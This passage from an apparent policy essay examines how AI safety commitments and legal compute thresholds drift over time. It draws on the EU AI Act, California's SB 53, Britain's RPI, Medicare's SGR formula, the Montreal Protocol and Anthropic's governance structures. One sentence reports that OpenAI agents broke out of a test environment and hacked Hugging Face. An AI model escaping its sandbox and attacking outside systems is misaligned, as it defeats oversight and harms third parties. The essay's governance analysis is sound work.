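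Whether the thresholds have become looser depends on their purpose. The 10^26 threshold should fall about sixfold a year if it was meant to identify a certain level of danger, but rise as companies train with more compute if it was meant to single out the few developers at the frontier. In April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. That threshold is therefore becoming too low to single out the frontier, while efficient training makes it too high to cover every model with the capabilities that once took 10^25 operations.

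### Why an efficiency index would not solve this yet

Nobody can measure algorithmic efficiency well enough to index the threshold to it, so that the threshold falls as training methods improve. The estimates that Ho and colleagues derived from the three Llama families range from no improvement to a fiftyfold reduction in compute each year. At these extremes, a threshold of 10^26 would either stay the same or fall to 8 × 10^20 after three years. Their central estimate was ninefold when they tracked the models with the best training methods, and sixfold when they tracked the most capable ones.

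Training efficiency may not improve at a single rate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a new model design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but 4 times as efficient at 10^25. An index based on small experiments would understate the gain for the models that matter most, and a company could raise or lower the index by choosing the size of the experiments.

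A fixed schedule would avoid the measurement problem but depend on a forecast made when the schedule was written. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. A drafter who lowered a 10^26 threshold at that rate would reach 2 × 10^25 after three years, more than 40 times the threshold that the sixfold rate gives. The two rates are not strictly comparable because one is for image classifiers and the other for language models, but in 2020 the 1.7-fold rate was a natural estimate to use.

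Even an accurate index would create a political problem. A compute threshold that starts at 10^26 and falls sixfold each year would reach 1.3 × 10^22 in five years, which is within a small laboratory's budget. That would be right if the capability were still as dangerous as lawmakers first thought, but if society had adapted to it by then, the law would burden researchers for little benefit. For now, a fixed compute threshold with an early review date and a second way to cover dangerous models below it is safer than an automatic formula.

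### How the EU and California can update their thresholds

The European Commission's *Article 51* lets the Commission amend the EU's threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, so an efficient model doesn't automatically avoid designation. It may do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

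Someone still has to use these powers. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 2023 figure, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, Bertuzzi reported. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, but in September the copy of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave 10^25. The Commission has a reason for caution, since companies planning a training run want to know which rules will apply when it ends. But without a deadline for updates, the number can become outdated while the people responsible for it attend to more urgent work.

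California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting January 1, 2027, which developers the state's law should cover, as the National Law Review notes. It can only advise the Legislature, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, and the Legislature would have to pass a new law to change the 10^26 threshold. The first recommendations are not due yet, and the threshold remains at its original value.

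SB 53 also contains fixed dollar amounts whose effect moves the other way. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and it defines a catastrophic risk partly by damage of $1 billion. At 3 percent annual inflation, $1 billion in ten years will be worth about $744 million in today's money, so somewhat smaller disasters will qualify. The revenue test will also cover more companies as the industry grows. But the strictest duties apply only to companies that also meet the compute test, so a rich developer whose models all stayed below 10^26 operations would avoid them.

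Adjusting the compute threshold would not fix every gap. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The governor had signed the law less than a year earlier, so it was probably too narrow from the start rather than having become outdated.

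In November 2026 the governor released recommendations that would reduce the state's reliance on the threshold. Under these proposals, which are not law, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and could cap the use of AI to design its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). California's response could matter elsewhere, because SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois (Ziosi, *Trust but Verify*, 2026).

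### How the RPI went wrong

Consumer prices are much easier to measure than algorithmic efficiency, and statisticians have measured them for a century. But the retail price index (RPI), which Britain used to adjust its RPI-X price caps, turned out to have a serious fault.

The fault was in how the index averaged prices. For many items, the RPI uses the Carli formula, which divides each price by the earlier price for the same product and takes the ordinary average of those ratios. The newer consumer prices index (CPI) uses the Jevons formula, which takes the geometric average instead. For two ratios, that is the square root of their product. An example from the Office for National Statistics, ONS (2018), shows why the difference matters.

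| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | £10 | £12.50 | £10 |
| Product B | £20 | £10 | £20 |
| Carli index | 100 | 87.5 | 122.5 |
| Jevons index | 100 | 79.1 | 100 |

In the second step, A's ratio is 0.8 and B's is 2, which average 1.4. This rise more than reverses the earlier fall, so the Carli index ends more than a fifth higher than it started, even though both prices are back where they began.

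The error grows when prices for the same item vary widely, as clothing prices do. In 2010 the ONS changed how it collected clothing prices, mainly to get a larger sample and reflect what people actually bought. The Royal Statistical Society's *The Retail Prices Index* describes the effect on the RPI as unforeseen. The change made the index worse by nearly doubling the difference that the formula made to measured inflation. The UK Statistics Authority's *RPI and CPI a tale of two formulae* (2017) records that between January 2010 and summer 2016, clothing prices rose 15 percent according to the CPI and 80 percent according to the RPI, based on the same data.

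The ONS considered changing the formula, but after a consultation it left the RPI alone in 2013. One reason was that users wanted continuity, particularly for the many long-term contracts and government bonds whose payments rose with the index. The UK Statistics Authority (2013) reassessed the RPI that March, and the index lost its status as a National Statistic, the official mark of quality, but the ONS kept publishing it.

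By 2018 the RPI was rising about one percentage point a year faster than CPIH, a version of the CPI that includes homeowners' housing costs. The formula accounted for about 0.7 points of the gap. Much of the rest came from differences in coverage and housing costs, including the RPI's use of house prices to estimate the cost of major repairs.

Utility regulators did not wait for the RPI to be fixed. The water regulator Ofwat began moving its price controls to CPIH in 2020, and Ofgem did so from 2021. Because CPIH rises more slowly than the RPI, a company's asset base also grows more slowly, so investors need a higher return on top of inflation to receive the same total. Ofwat softened the change by keeping half of each water company's existing asset base on the RPI for the first five years.

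The RPI is due to adopt CPIH's data and methods in February 2030. After a government consultation on the reform, the UK finance minister refused to allow an earlier date because some of the affected government bonds would not mature until then. Contracts that name the RPI will keep the same wording, but their payments will probably grow more slowly.

### What a one-point error costs

Suppose a commitment starts at $100 million a year and follows an index that rises 3 percent a year when true inflation is 2 percent. After ten years the number is $134 million instead of $122 million, which is about 10 percent too high, and the excess over the decade totals about $64 million.

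If the number is a ceiling, it is 10 percent too loose. If it is a floor, the promisor has to do 10 percent more than anyone intended and can fairly complain. An index that runs one point too low has the opposite effects.

A fixed correction can remove an error only if the error is steady. If the RPI had always run one point too high, a regulator who knew this could have raised X by one, but the RPI's error varied. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Consumer Price indices in the UK* (2016), the effect of the formula averaged 0.6 points a year from the introduction of the CPI, but 0.9 points over the last five years of that period. In 2008 and 2009, falling house prices pushed the RPI sharply down relative to CPIH, so correcting for its usual excess would have increased the error.

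A 10 percent error over ten years is still small compared with the harm from choosing the wrong index. In the earlier example, a pledge tied to consumer prices lost 69 percent of its value in five years when research costs surged. A drafter should spend more time checking that the index tracks the commitment's purpose than trying to eliminate small errors in it.

### Rules for writing an escalator, and their costs

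A company should not publish the index that adjusts its own commitment. If Anthropic tied a safety budget to its own estimate of research costs, it could lower the budget by changing how it calculates the estimate. A statistical office has no such interest, but it may refuse to fix a fault in its index because thousands of other users prefer continuity. It also publishes averages for the whole economy, which may not match an AI company's costs well.

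No official index exists for the quantities that matter most in AI. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind produced the sixfold estimate with funding from Google DeepMind, a company that a commitment based on the estimate might bind. Nothing suggests that this biased the result, but a drafter would want a publisher more independent of the industry. The commitment should also specify which edition of the index applies, because capability scores can shift when the publisher adds new models and tests.

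A commitment that uses an index needs a procedure for replacing it. The drafter should name the events that start the procedure, such as the publisher discontinuing the index or an official body withdrawing its approval. Under the second condition, contracts tied to the RPI would have switched in 2013 instead of waiting until 2030. The new index should take over from the last value of the old one:

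new number = number at the switch × (new index now / new index at the switch)

This prevents a sudden jump, but the number may grow at a different rate afterwards, so one side gains and the other has a reason to deny that the event has occurred. Naming the successor in advance leaves less to argue about, but the successor may itself be discontinued. In 2013, the ONS left the RPI's formula unchanged and introduced an alternative called RPIJ, which it discontinued four years later.

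Upper and lower limits on annual movement protect against a faulty index or an unusual year. A ceiling most needs the upper limit, so that a bad index can't raise it very far before someone notices, while a floor most needs the lower limit, often zero, so that it doesn't fall when the index does. But limits also block real changes. If a floor on research spending can rise by at most 10 percent a year while research costs rise 30 percent, after five years it will pay for only 43 percent of the original research. The drafter can let the unused part of a rise carry over to later years, but if costs rise quickly for several years in a row, the carried amount keeps growing and the floor doesn't catch up.

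Finally, the commitment should state its purpose, and someone should regularly check the escalator against that purpose by comparing the number's current effective value with its effective value at the start. With a fixed compute threshold, this check would have exposed the problem early, because lawmakers would have had to decide whether they meant a level of danger or a position at the frontier. The check is expensive and often uncertain, since a drafter who could easily measure effective value could have used it as the index. A stated purpose also lets the promisor argue for lowering the number whenever it can show that the purpose now costs less to achieve, and sometimes that argument will be right.

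Applied to the invented pledge, these rules might produce the following clause:

> The purpose of this floor is to buy as much safety research each year as $100 million bought in 2027. Each January the floor will rise by the annual percentage change in the government's index of employment costs plus 5 percentage points, but never by less than 0 or more than 20 percent. Any rise above 20 percent carries over to the next year. If the government stops publishing the index, its consumer price index will replace it from the last published value. Each year an outside auditor will publish the value, at 2027 research costs, of what the floor buys. If that value is below $90 million or above $110 million, the board will review the 5-point addition within three months.

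This clause has at least seven parameters that someone could later loosen, whereas the original escalator had one, a rise of 5 percent a year. Few readers will work out next year's floor under this clause. A fixed schedule is usually better for a pledge of two or three years, because the forecast has little time to go wrong and anyone can check the number with a calculator.

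## Writing the rules for changing the number

AI companies often choose a number before they understand the technology well, so they should expect to change it. If the rules make that too hard, a company will eventually break or abandon its promise, when a more flexible one might have lasted. This is the best argument against strict amendment rules, and there is strong evidence for it from Medicare, the US government's health insurance program mainly for people over 65.

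### The formula that Congress kept overriding

In 1997 Congress adopted a formula called the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) to set the yearly change in Medicare's fees for doctors. The formula compared total spending on doctors' services with a target that grew roughly in line with the economy. If spending exceeded the target, fees had to fall in later years until Medicare had recovered the excess.

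Spending first exceeded the target in 2002, and Medicare cut fees by 4.8 percent. Congress overrode every later cut. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015) counts 17 laws between 2003 and April 2014 that overrode cuts by freezing fees or raising them by up to 2.2 percent. The longest override lasted two years and the shortest one month. The table shows the 2002 cut and four of the later ones, including the April 2015 figure from Brookings' *A primer on Medicare physician payment reform and the SGR*.

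| Date due | Cut under the formula | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 4.8 percent | Took effect |
| January 2012 | 27.4 percent | Congress overrode it |
| January 2013 | 26.5 percent | Congress overrode it |
| January 2014 | 20.1 percent | Congress overrode it |
| April 2015 | 21.2 percent | Congress repealed the formula |

The cuts became so large because Congress kept suspending the formula without correcting it. Starting in 2006, each override specified that once it expired, Medicare would calculate fees as if the override had never existed. If a formula requires a 5 percent cut every year and Congress freezes fees for five years, the cut due when the freeze ends is 23 percent.

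Repeal also looked expensive because official budget forecasts had to assume that the cuts would happen. In July 2012, the estimated cost of just freezing fees for ten years was $273 billion. Congress abolished the formula in 2015 and wrote fixed yearly changes into the law, according to the American Medical Association's *History of Medicare Conversion Factor Under the SGR*.

The formula had some effect even while Congress was overriding it. *The Sustainable Growth Rate* (2015), from CRFB, a group that campaigns for smaller budget deficits, calls the formula a clear failure as a way to set fees but credits it with forcing Congress to act. By the group's count, Congress had offset 98 percent of the overrides since 2004, though it sometimes used gimmicks or savings that would arrive up to ten years later.

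Medicare therefore only partly supports the argument for flexibility. Congress could always change doctors' fees with an ordinary law, and it did so 17 times, but suspending a cut for a few months was much easier than agreeing on a better formula. A commitment needs regular opportunities to correct the number permanently, and temporary exceptions should be short and hard to repeat.

### Seven clauses for the invented pledge

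The clauses below would apply to the hypothetical pledge to spend at least $100 million a year on safety research. A change to any parameter counts as loosening if it could reduce the research the company has to fund, and doubtful cases count as loosening too. The rules also cover changes to the clauses themselves, because otherwise the board could repeal one by a simple majority and lower the floor the next day.

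> 1. The board will review the floor in January 2030 and every two years after that. An outside auditor will publish a report three months before each review.
> 2. A change that loosens this commitment will take effect no sooner than 90 days after the company publishes its full text. A change that tightens it may take effect immediately.
> 3. With the text, the company will publish its reasons, its evidence, and the floor's effective value in 2027, before the change, and after it.
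> 4. The board may tighten this commitment by a simple majority. It may loosen it only if three quarters of all directors vote to do so.
> 5. The company may replace the floor with another measure only if the auditor confirms that the new measure would have required at least as much safety research in each of the past three years.
> 6. If paying the full amount would leave the company unable to pay its debts, the board may suspend the floor for up to 90 days. The suspension ends automatically, and the board may not use this power again for two years. The company will make up the missing spending within a year.
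> 7. If the board has not voted on the floor by the end of March in a review year, the floor will rise by 10 percent, and by another 10 percent each year until the board votes.

A fixed review date prevents neglect and makes it harder for a company to wait until a change suits it. The auditor's report comes first so that the board sees the evidence before anyone has proposed a number. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, similarly requires its members to assess its limits at least every four years and to appoint panels of experts at least a year before each assessment.

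Without a notice period, outsiders learn about a looser number when it is too late to object. Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its safety policy on or before the day it takes effect, so it can give zero days' notice. During a long notice period, though, the company has to keep following a rule it considers wrong.

A company that has to publish its reasons can't present a reduction as a clarification. The clause also requires three figures that a reader can compare, in case the reasons are evasive.

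On a board of nine, five directors could tighten the pledge and seven would have to agree to loosen it. This rule protects against a narrow majority under financial pressure, provided some directors are independent enough to refuse. It doesn't prevent rising costs from reducing the value of a floor, because that loosening happens without a vote.

Without the clause on replacements, a company could avoid the higher majority. It could exchange its spending floor for a promise to employ 200 safety researchers, say that the new promise was just as good, and later hire cheaper ones. The clause uses the past three years because the company can no longer change them. Under a similar rule, Anthropic may change the details of its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons but will maintain "equally or more robust measures". Anthropic itself judges whether the new measures are equally robust,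 whereas the clause here gives that decision to the auditor.

An emergency waiver that expires automatically can still become permanent if it can be renewed. Every Medicare override expired, but Congress usually passed another. The ban on repeating a waiver is therefore essential. The short duration is also essential, because it keeps the shortfall small enough to make up later. Suspending a $100 million annual floor for 90 days leaves a shortfall of at most about $25 million, while suspending it for two years would leave $200 million, which the company would probably ask to cancel.

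The default rule gives the company a reason to hold the review. Medicare also had a strict default, but its fee cut of more than 20 percent was so severe that nobody expected Congress to allow it. A 10 percent rise is unwelcome but affordable. If the board ignored its review for three years, the floor would reach $133 million, and the company would have paid each increase as it came due instead of facing them all at once.

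### How the ozone treaty tightened its limits

The clause on replacements applies only when the company changes what it measures. If its condition also applied to the number itself, the company could never lower the floor in real terms. That would be a one-way rule, one that makes tightening easy and loosening hard or impossible.

The Montreal Protocol came close to this in 1987. Its first limits covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Countries had to freeze their consumption at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80 percent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 percent from July 1998. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1988) has different voting rules for raising these limits and for lowering them.

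| Decision | Votes needed if there was no consensus |
|---|---|
| Tighten the limits | Two thirds of the countries voting, with at least half of members' consumption |
| Cancel the cut to 50 percent | Two thirds of the countries voting, with at least two thirds of members' consumption |

Countries with a little over a third of consumption could therefore keep the planned cut in place, while blocking a stricter limit took countries with more than half. The negotiators had considered a weaker rule. Under a draft kept by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), countries with half of global consumption could have cancelled the cut.

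The treaty also let members tighten its limits quickly. Members had to receive a proposal six months before the meeting, and a decision normally took effect six months after they received formal notice of it. The decision bound every member, including those that had voted against it, and unlike an amendment, it did not need to be ratified. Members agreed on their first adjustments on June 29, 1990, and these entered into force on March 7, 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The European Community did not approve the amendment from the same meeting until December 1991, as the Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* (1991) records.

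Members later tightened the limits repeatedly. A later version of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* limits CFC consumption in developed countries to 25 percent of the 1986 level from 1994 and to zero from 1996, with exceptions for essential uses. The original treaty would still have allowed 80 percent in 1996. In 1995, members lowered a figure in the limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which had replaced many CFCs, from 3.1 to 2.8 percent (UNEP, *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*). They adjusted the HCFC limits again in 2007.

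The treaty let countries consume CFCs up to 150 percent of the 1986 level from July 1991 to December 1992. That period lasted 18 months, so the higher number did not loosen the yearly limit, which was still 100 percent.

The voting rules were only one reason for this success. The treaty also created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, and it restricted trade with countries that stayed outside. New scientific findings kept supporting stricter limits, so members rarely needed to loosen one. When they did need flexibility, they could allow essential uses, and in 2018 they used the adjustment procedure to let countries keep using small amounts of HCFCs for purposes such as making rocket engines.

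A country can still leave the treaty with a year's notice after four years under the first CFC limit, but none has. A country that left would face the trade restrictions, so a government that disliked a new limit had a strong reason to stay and argue.

### How the Paris Agreement lets countries judge their own progress

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own climate target and submits a new one every five years. Article 4.3 provides that each new target "will represent a progression" beyond the current one. Article 4.11, as quoted in Lewik's *Adjusting of the nationally determined contribution (Article 4, Paris Agreement, Climatic Change)*, allows a country to adjust its target at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". Neither article provides for a weaker target.

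Lawyers disagree about whether Article 4.3 is binding. In July 2025, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) advised that targets "must become more demanding over time". In *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations*, Rajamani doubts that the word "will" in Article 4.3 can be read this way. Eleven of the nineteen provisions in Article 4 use "shall", which creates a duty, and the other uses of "will" in Article 4 are predictions. Rajamani concludes that the agreement creates a strong expectation of progress but no obligation.

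The negotiating history supports a stricter reading. In *States' Obligations in Relation to Nationally Determined Contributions under the Paris Agreement*, Shmakova (2026) notes that the negotiators considered letting countries lower their targets in emergencies or other special circumstances, but rejected every version. Shmakova concludes that the agreement generally prohibits weaker targets, although the Inter-American Court of Human Rights would allow them in exceptional cases with an objective justification.

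Whichever reading is right, no body under the agreement has the power to review the content of a country's target. A country can also satisfy the rule on paper by changing the base year. Suppose a country emitted 1,000 million tons in 2005 and 1,200 million in 2013. Its old target was to cut emissions to 40 percent below the 2005 level, which is 600 million tons. It now promises to cut them to 45 percent below the 2013 level. The percentage has risen, but the new target allows 660 million tons.

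Governments' targets together still fall short of the agreement's temperature goal, and Rajamani reports that the vast majority of the 2035 targets are incompatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C. Many countries also missed the deadline for submitting them. Countries have no legal duty to achieve the targets they submit, as a United Nations legal note explains. Kustova, Dietz and colleagues (2025) describe a deliberate trade-off in which flexibility made the agreement more robust but often less effective.

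Leaving is also easy. After its first three years as a member, a country can leave by giving one year's notice. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. A one-way rule can't hold a government that would rather leave than keep its target, and it may encourage a government to leave when it only wanted to relax the target slightly.

A one-way rule can also lead a company to promise less at the start. Suppose a company could afford $100 million of safety research in most years but fears a bad year in which it could afford only $60 million. If it can never lower the floor, it has a good reason to promise only $60 million. If the rule allows reductions with notice and a higher majority, the company might promise $100 million from the start.

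One-way rules, which allow a commitment to be tightened but not loosened, are most useful when new evidence is likely to favor stricter limits and an independent body judges what counts as stricter. They also suit a commitment's base and definitions, because a company rarely needs a looser definition to correct a number. For a spending floor whose costs are hard to predict, it is better to make loosening difficult than to prohibit it.

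### New Zealand's inflation target

New Zealand loosened its inflation target publicly. A 1989 law required the finance minister and the head of the central bank to publish an agreement on the target. The first agreement, in 1990, set a range of 0 to 2 percent. A new coalition government widened it to 0 to 3 percent in December 1996, and in September 2002 the range became 1 to 3 percent. The table shows what each range would allow if inflation stayed at the middle or top of that range for ten years.

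| Agreed in | Range | Prices after ten years at the middle (start = 100) | Prices after ten years at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0 to 2 percent | 110 | 122 |
| 1996 | 0 to 3 percent | 116 | 134 |
| 2002 | 1 to 3 percent | 122 | 134 |

The middle of the range doubled in twelve years, from 1 percent to 2. It rose half a point at a time while the target remained formally in force, so this was parameter drift even though nobody hid it. The 2002 agreement kept the top of the range at 3 percent but required the bank to meet the target "on average over the medium term", which gave it more room to exceed 3 percent for a while.

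There was a good case for both changes. With a range of only two points, the bank might have to change interest rates sharply when prices moved slightly, which could do more harm than slightly higher inflation. Price indexes also tend to overstate inflation, so a measured rate of zero can mean prices are falling. Falling prices are hard to reverse because a central bank can't cut interest rates far below zero. By 2002, Canada had used a range of 1 to 3 percent for years. Inflation in New Zealand also stayed far below the rates of the 1970s and 1980s, which often exceeded 10 percent.

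The changes also helped the government. Underlying inflation had risen slightly above 2 percent before the first change, and a looser target reduced the pressure for high interest rates. But the target still served its purpose of keeping inflation low, and anyone could read the old and new agreements, so both changes look more like corrections than evasions. A company could still weaken a commitment much more through a series of small changes that each seem reasonable. The clause on published reasons therefore requires a comparison with the 2027 version as well as the previous one.

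New Zealand's law also contained a well-designed waiver. The government could publicly order the bank to pursue a different goal for up to twelve months, and the order then expired unless the government openly renewed it. A minister who wanted higher inflation before an election could still get it, but only through a public order.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some AI companies reserve the right to do less if a competitor does less. The usual argument is that a careful company gains little by holding back while careless ones move ahead. A stronger argument is that a company can persuade rivals to keep their commitments by threatening to relax its own.

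Suppose three companies can each adopt a safeguard that costs the company 3 and reduces risks for all three, which is worth 2 to each. A company acting alone pays 3 and gains 2, so it has no reason to start. If all three adopt the safeguard, each gains 6 and pays 3, for a net gain of 3. One company could then drop its safeguard and raise its net gain to 4, because it would still benefit from the other two. But if the others would respond by dropping theirs, its net gain would fall to 0, so it does better by keeping its promise.

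The threat works only if companies can see what their rivals are doing. If one wrongly concludes that another has dropped a safeguard, the rule leads all three to drop it, even though each wanted to keep it.

Numeric commitments can weaken more gradually. Suppose three companies each promise to spend 20 percent of their compute on safety, but each may lower its share to match the rival with the lowest share. They can't inspect each other's records, and each underestimates its rivals' shares by a tenth of their true value. The first company thinks a rival is at 18 percent and cuts its own share to 18. The next estimates that the first is at about 16 and cuts to that level. After six such cuts, the latest company to cut is below 11 percent, and every company can cite another as its reason. The shares may never recover, because each company is waiting for another to raise its share first.

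A narrower clause can prevent most of this:

> The company may lower the floor to no less than $80 million if an independent reviewer confirms, from audited or published evidence, that a competitor with comparable models spends less than $50 million a year on safety research. A competitor that has lowered its spending in response to another company does not count. The lower floor will last six months, or until the reviewer confirms that the competitor's spending has returned to $50 million, if that happens sooner.

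The requirement for proof is the most important part because it decides what happens when the facts are unknown. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its commitments about competitors applies, and that it will then use its best judgment. Uncertainty usually leaves the company free to continue under those commitments, but under the clause above it would leave the floor at $100 million.

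Excluding competitors that were themselves responding to someone else stops each company from using the previous company's change as an excuse for its own. The $80 million minimum limits the damage if the reviewer is wrong, and the expiry date requires the company to prove its case again. Even so, restoring a budget is easier than undoing the release of a dangerous model, so a company should be much slower to accept such a clause for a safety threshold.

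Anthropic's policy includes some of these protections for a related argument. If the company considers the industry's overall risk high and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that rivals would create much of that risk anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe its efforts to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The policy sets no expiry date for such a decision, but Anthropic must publish a new report every three to six months, so it would have to defend its reasoning again.

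Proof takes time, and a rival could gain a large lead before a reviewer finishes, which is a serious problem in a close race. A company worried about this could ask for a faster review, but requiring proof does little if the company may relax its commitment first and provide the proof later. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries outside the agreement, while its members kept their own limits. An AI company can't restrict trade with a rival in this way, but governments and large customers could.

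### Conflicts between the clauses, and the three to keep

The emergency waiver conflicts with the notice period because it immediately suspends a floor that the company otherwise needs 90 days to lower. The two are compatible if the waiver also lasts 90 days. A company in serious trouble can then suspend the floor and announce a permanent reduction on the same day, and the reduction takes effect as the suspension ends.

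The higher majority required to lower the floor can conflict with the default that raises it by 10 percent. Suppose six of the nine directors want to lower the floor, but doing so takes seven votes. If the default applied whenever the board failed to agree on a change, the other three directors could raise the floor by refusing to compromise. The default should therefore apply only when the board has not voted, although this means a number that most directors consider wrong can remain in force until the next review.

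Requiring published evidence also makes it harder to use a clause about rivals, because much of the relevant information is confidential. An independent reviewer could examine the evidence privately and publish only the finding, though the public would then have to trust the reviewer.

A drafter who can get only three of the seven clauses should usually choose the fixed review date, the default if no review happens, and notice before loosening. The review date and the default protect against loosening through neglect, which a higher majority can't prevent. Notice protects against loosening through an edit, because outsiders can compare the two texts and object before the new one applies. Published reasons would help, but California already requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially change their safety frameworks. How well a higher majority works depends on who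 the directors are, and the clause on replacements depends on finding a good auditor.

The emergency waiver is the easiest of the seven to give up. Without it, a company in difficulty can still lower the floor after 90 days, as long as it does so publicly. If a pledge lasts only two or three years, the review date and default matter much less, and the drafter should ask for published reasons and the higher majority instead.

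## Deciding who may change the number and who can enforce it

The seven clauses for the invented pledge leave the company's board in charge of the number. If the board ignored the notice period and cut the floor overnight, outsiders could complain but probably couldn't sue. To prevent this, a drafter has to give someone else the power to refuse a change, to penalize a breach, or both. The table lists seven possible holders of these powers, roughly from weakest to strongest.

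| Holder | Who can loosen the number | Who can object | Remedy | How the holder could be captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Executives | Employees | Publicity, resignations | It already gains from a looser number |
| Board | A majority of directors | Dissenting directors, shareholders | New directors, rarely a lawsuit | Founders or investors choose the directors |
| Separate trust | The board, unless the trust has a veto | Trustees | New directors | Job offers, reliance on the company's information |
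| Contract counterparty | Both parties together | Either party | Damages or a court order | The company offers it something better |
| State attorney general | The company, within the terms it signed | The attorney general | A lawsuit | Elections, the company's importance to the state |
| Statute | The legislature, or the company if the law lets it write its own number | Whoever the law allows to sue | Fines, court orders | Lobbying |
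| Regulator subject to appeal | The regulator, after consultation | The company and, ideally, the public's representatives | Binding orders, fines, a new decision on appeal | Reliance on the company's information and staff |

The order can change from case to case. A determined counterparty may protect a number better than a statute with small fines.

### Management and the board

Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so it can loosen a threshold even if every trustee objects. The officer also makes judgment calls on what the policy means, so management can loosen a definition without any vote.

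Employees are most likely to notice a breach. Anthropic lets them report possible breaches anonymously and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. These measures make a breach harder to hide, but they offer no remedy when the board has properly approved a looser number.

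Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, Delaware law lets stockholders sue over how its directors balance profit against its public purpose, but only if they hold a minimum stake. Most stockholders would gain if an expensive commitment became cheaper, so they have little financial reason to sue.

A recent pledge shows how much control a board can keep. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 percent of the company's shares to a new fund, if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2 percent, "at the board's discretion", for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. Suppose the company becomes ten times as valuable as the baseline. If each step is 50 percent above the last, it has passed five steps and the fund could hold 15 percent. If each step is half of the original baseline, it has passed 18 steps and the fund could hold 41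 percent. Under either reading, the board could leave the fund at 5 percent.

Nobody outside Anthropic could easily claim the missing shares, because the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as donations to nonprofits and direct payments to people. That is an advantage if nobody yet knows who will need the money. But a state attorney general would have supervised a charity's assets.

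### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust is a stronger holder than the board because its members should have nothing to gain from a looser number. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees whom Anthropic has tried to insulate from any financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special class of stock with no economic value. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its planned stock market listing, says this stock generally lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the directors.

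The Trust's power to replace directors is large, but it is a clumsy way to protect a number. If the board loosened a threshold against the Trust's advice, the trustees could replace directors and hope the new ones reversed the change, but the looser threshold would apply in the meantime. Trustees would also hesitate to remove directors over one disputed parameter. The simplest improvement is to change "in consultation with" to "with the approval of" for any change that loosens the policy. Anthropic already gives the Trust approval rights over narrower matters, such as the choice of external reviewers.

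The Trust has not always had even the board majority it is entitled to. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post, described the seven seats as they stood in early October. The Trust was entitled to fill four, but one of its directors had resigned in May, leaving it with three. Shareholders had elected the other three directors. If the two groups disagreed, the chief executive, whom the common shareholders had elected, could break the tie.

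The Trust could also lose its independence gradually. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee. But trustees who know that such jobs exist have an incentive to stay on good terms with management. Banning trustees from working for the company for two years after they leave would reduce that incentive, though it might put off some of the best candidates.

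Outsiders can't fully judge how secure the Trust is, either. The company's charter lets shareholders convert the special stock into ordinary shares only if the Trust agrees. But the agreement that governs the Trust was not public when loops wrote, and loops presumed that it gave a large majority of shareholders some way to dissolve the Trust.

After the planned listing, a company controlled by Anthropic's seven co-founders would hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. New investors could not force Anthropic to drop a costly commitment, but they also could not stop the founders from dropping it. The Trust's control of the board also exempts Anthropic from a Nasdaq rule that requires an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president on that committee, as the Reuters report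 in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains.

### Contracts and the Windfall Clause

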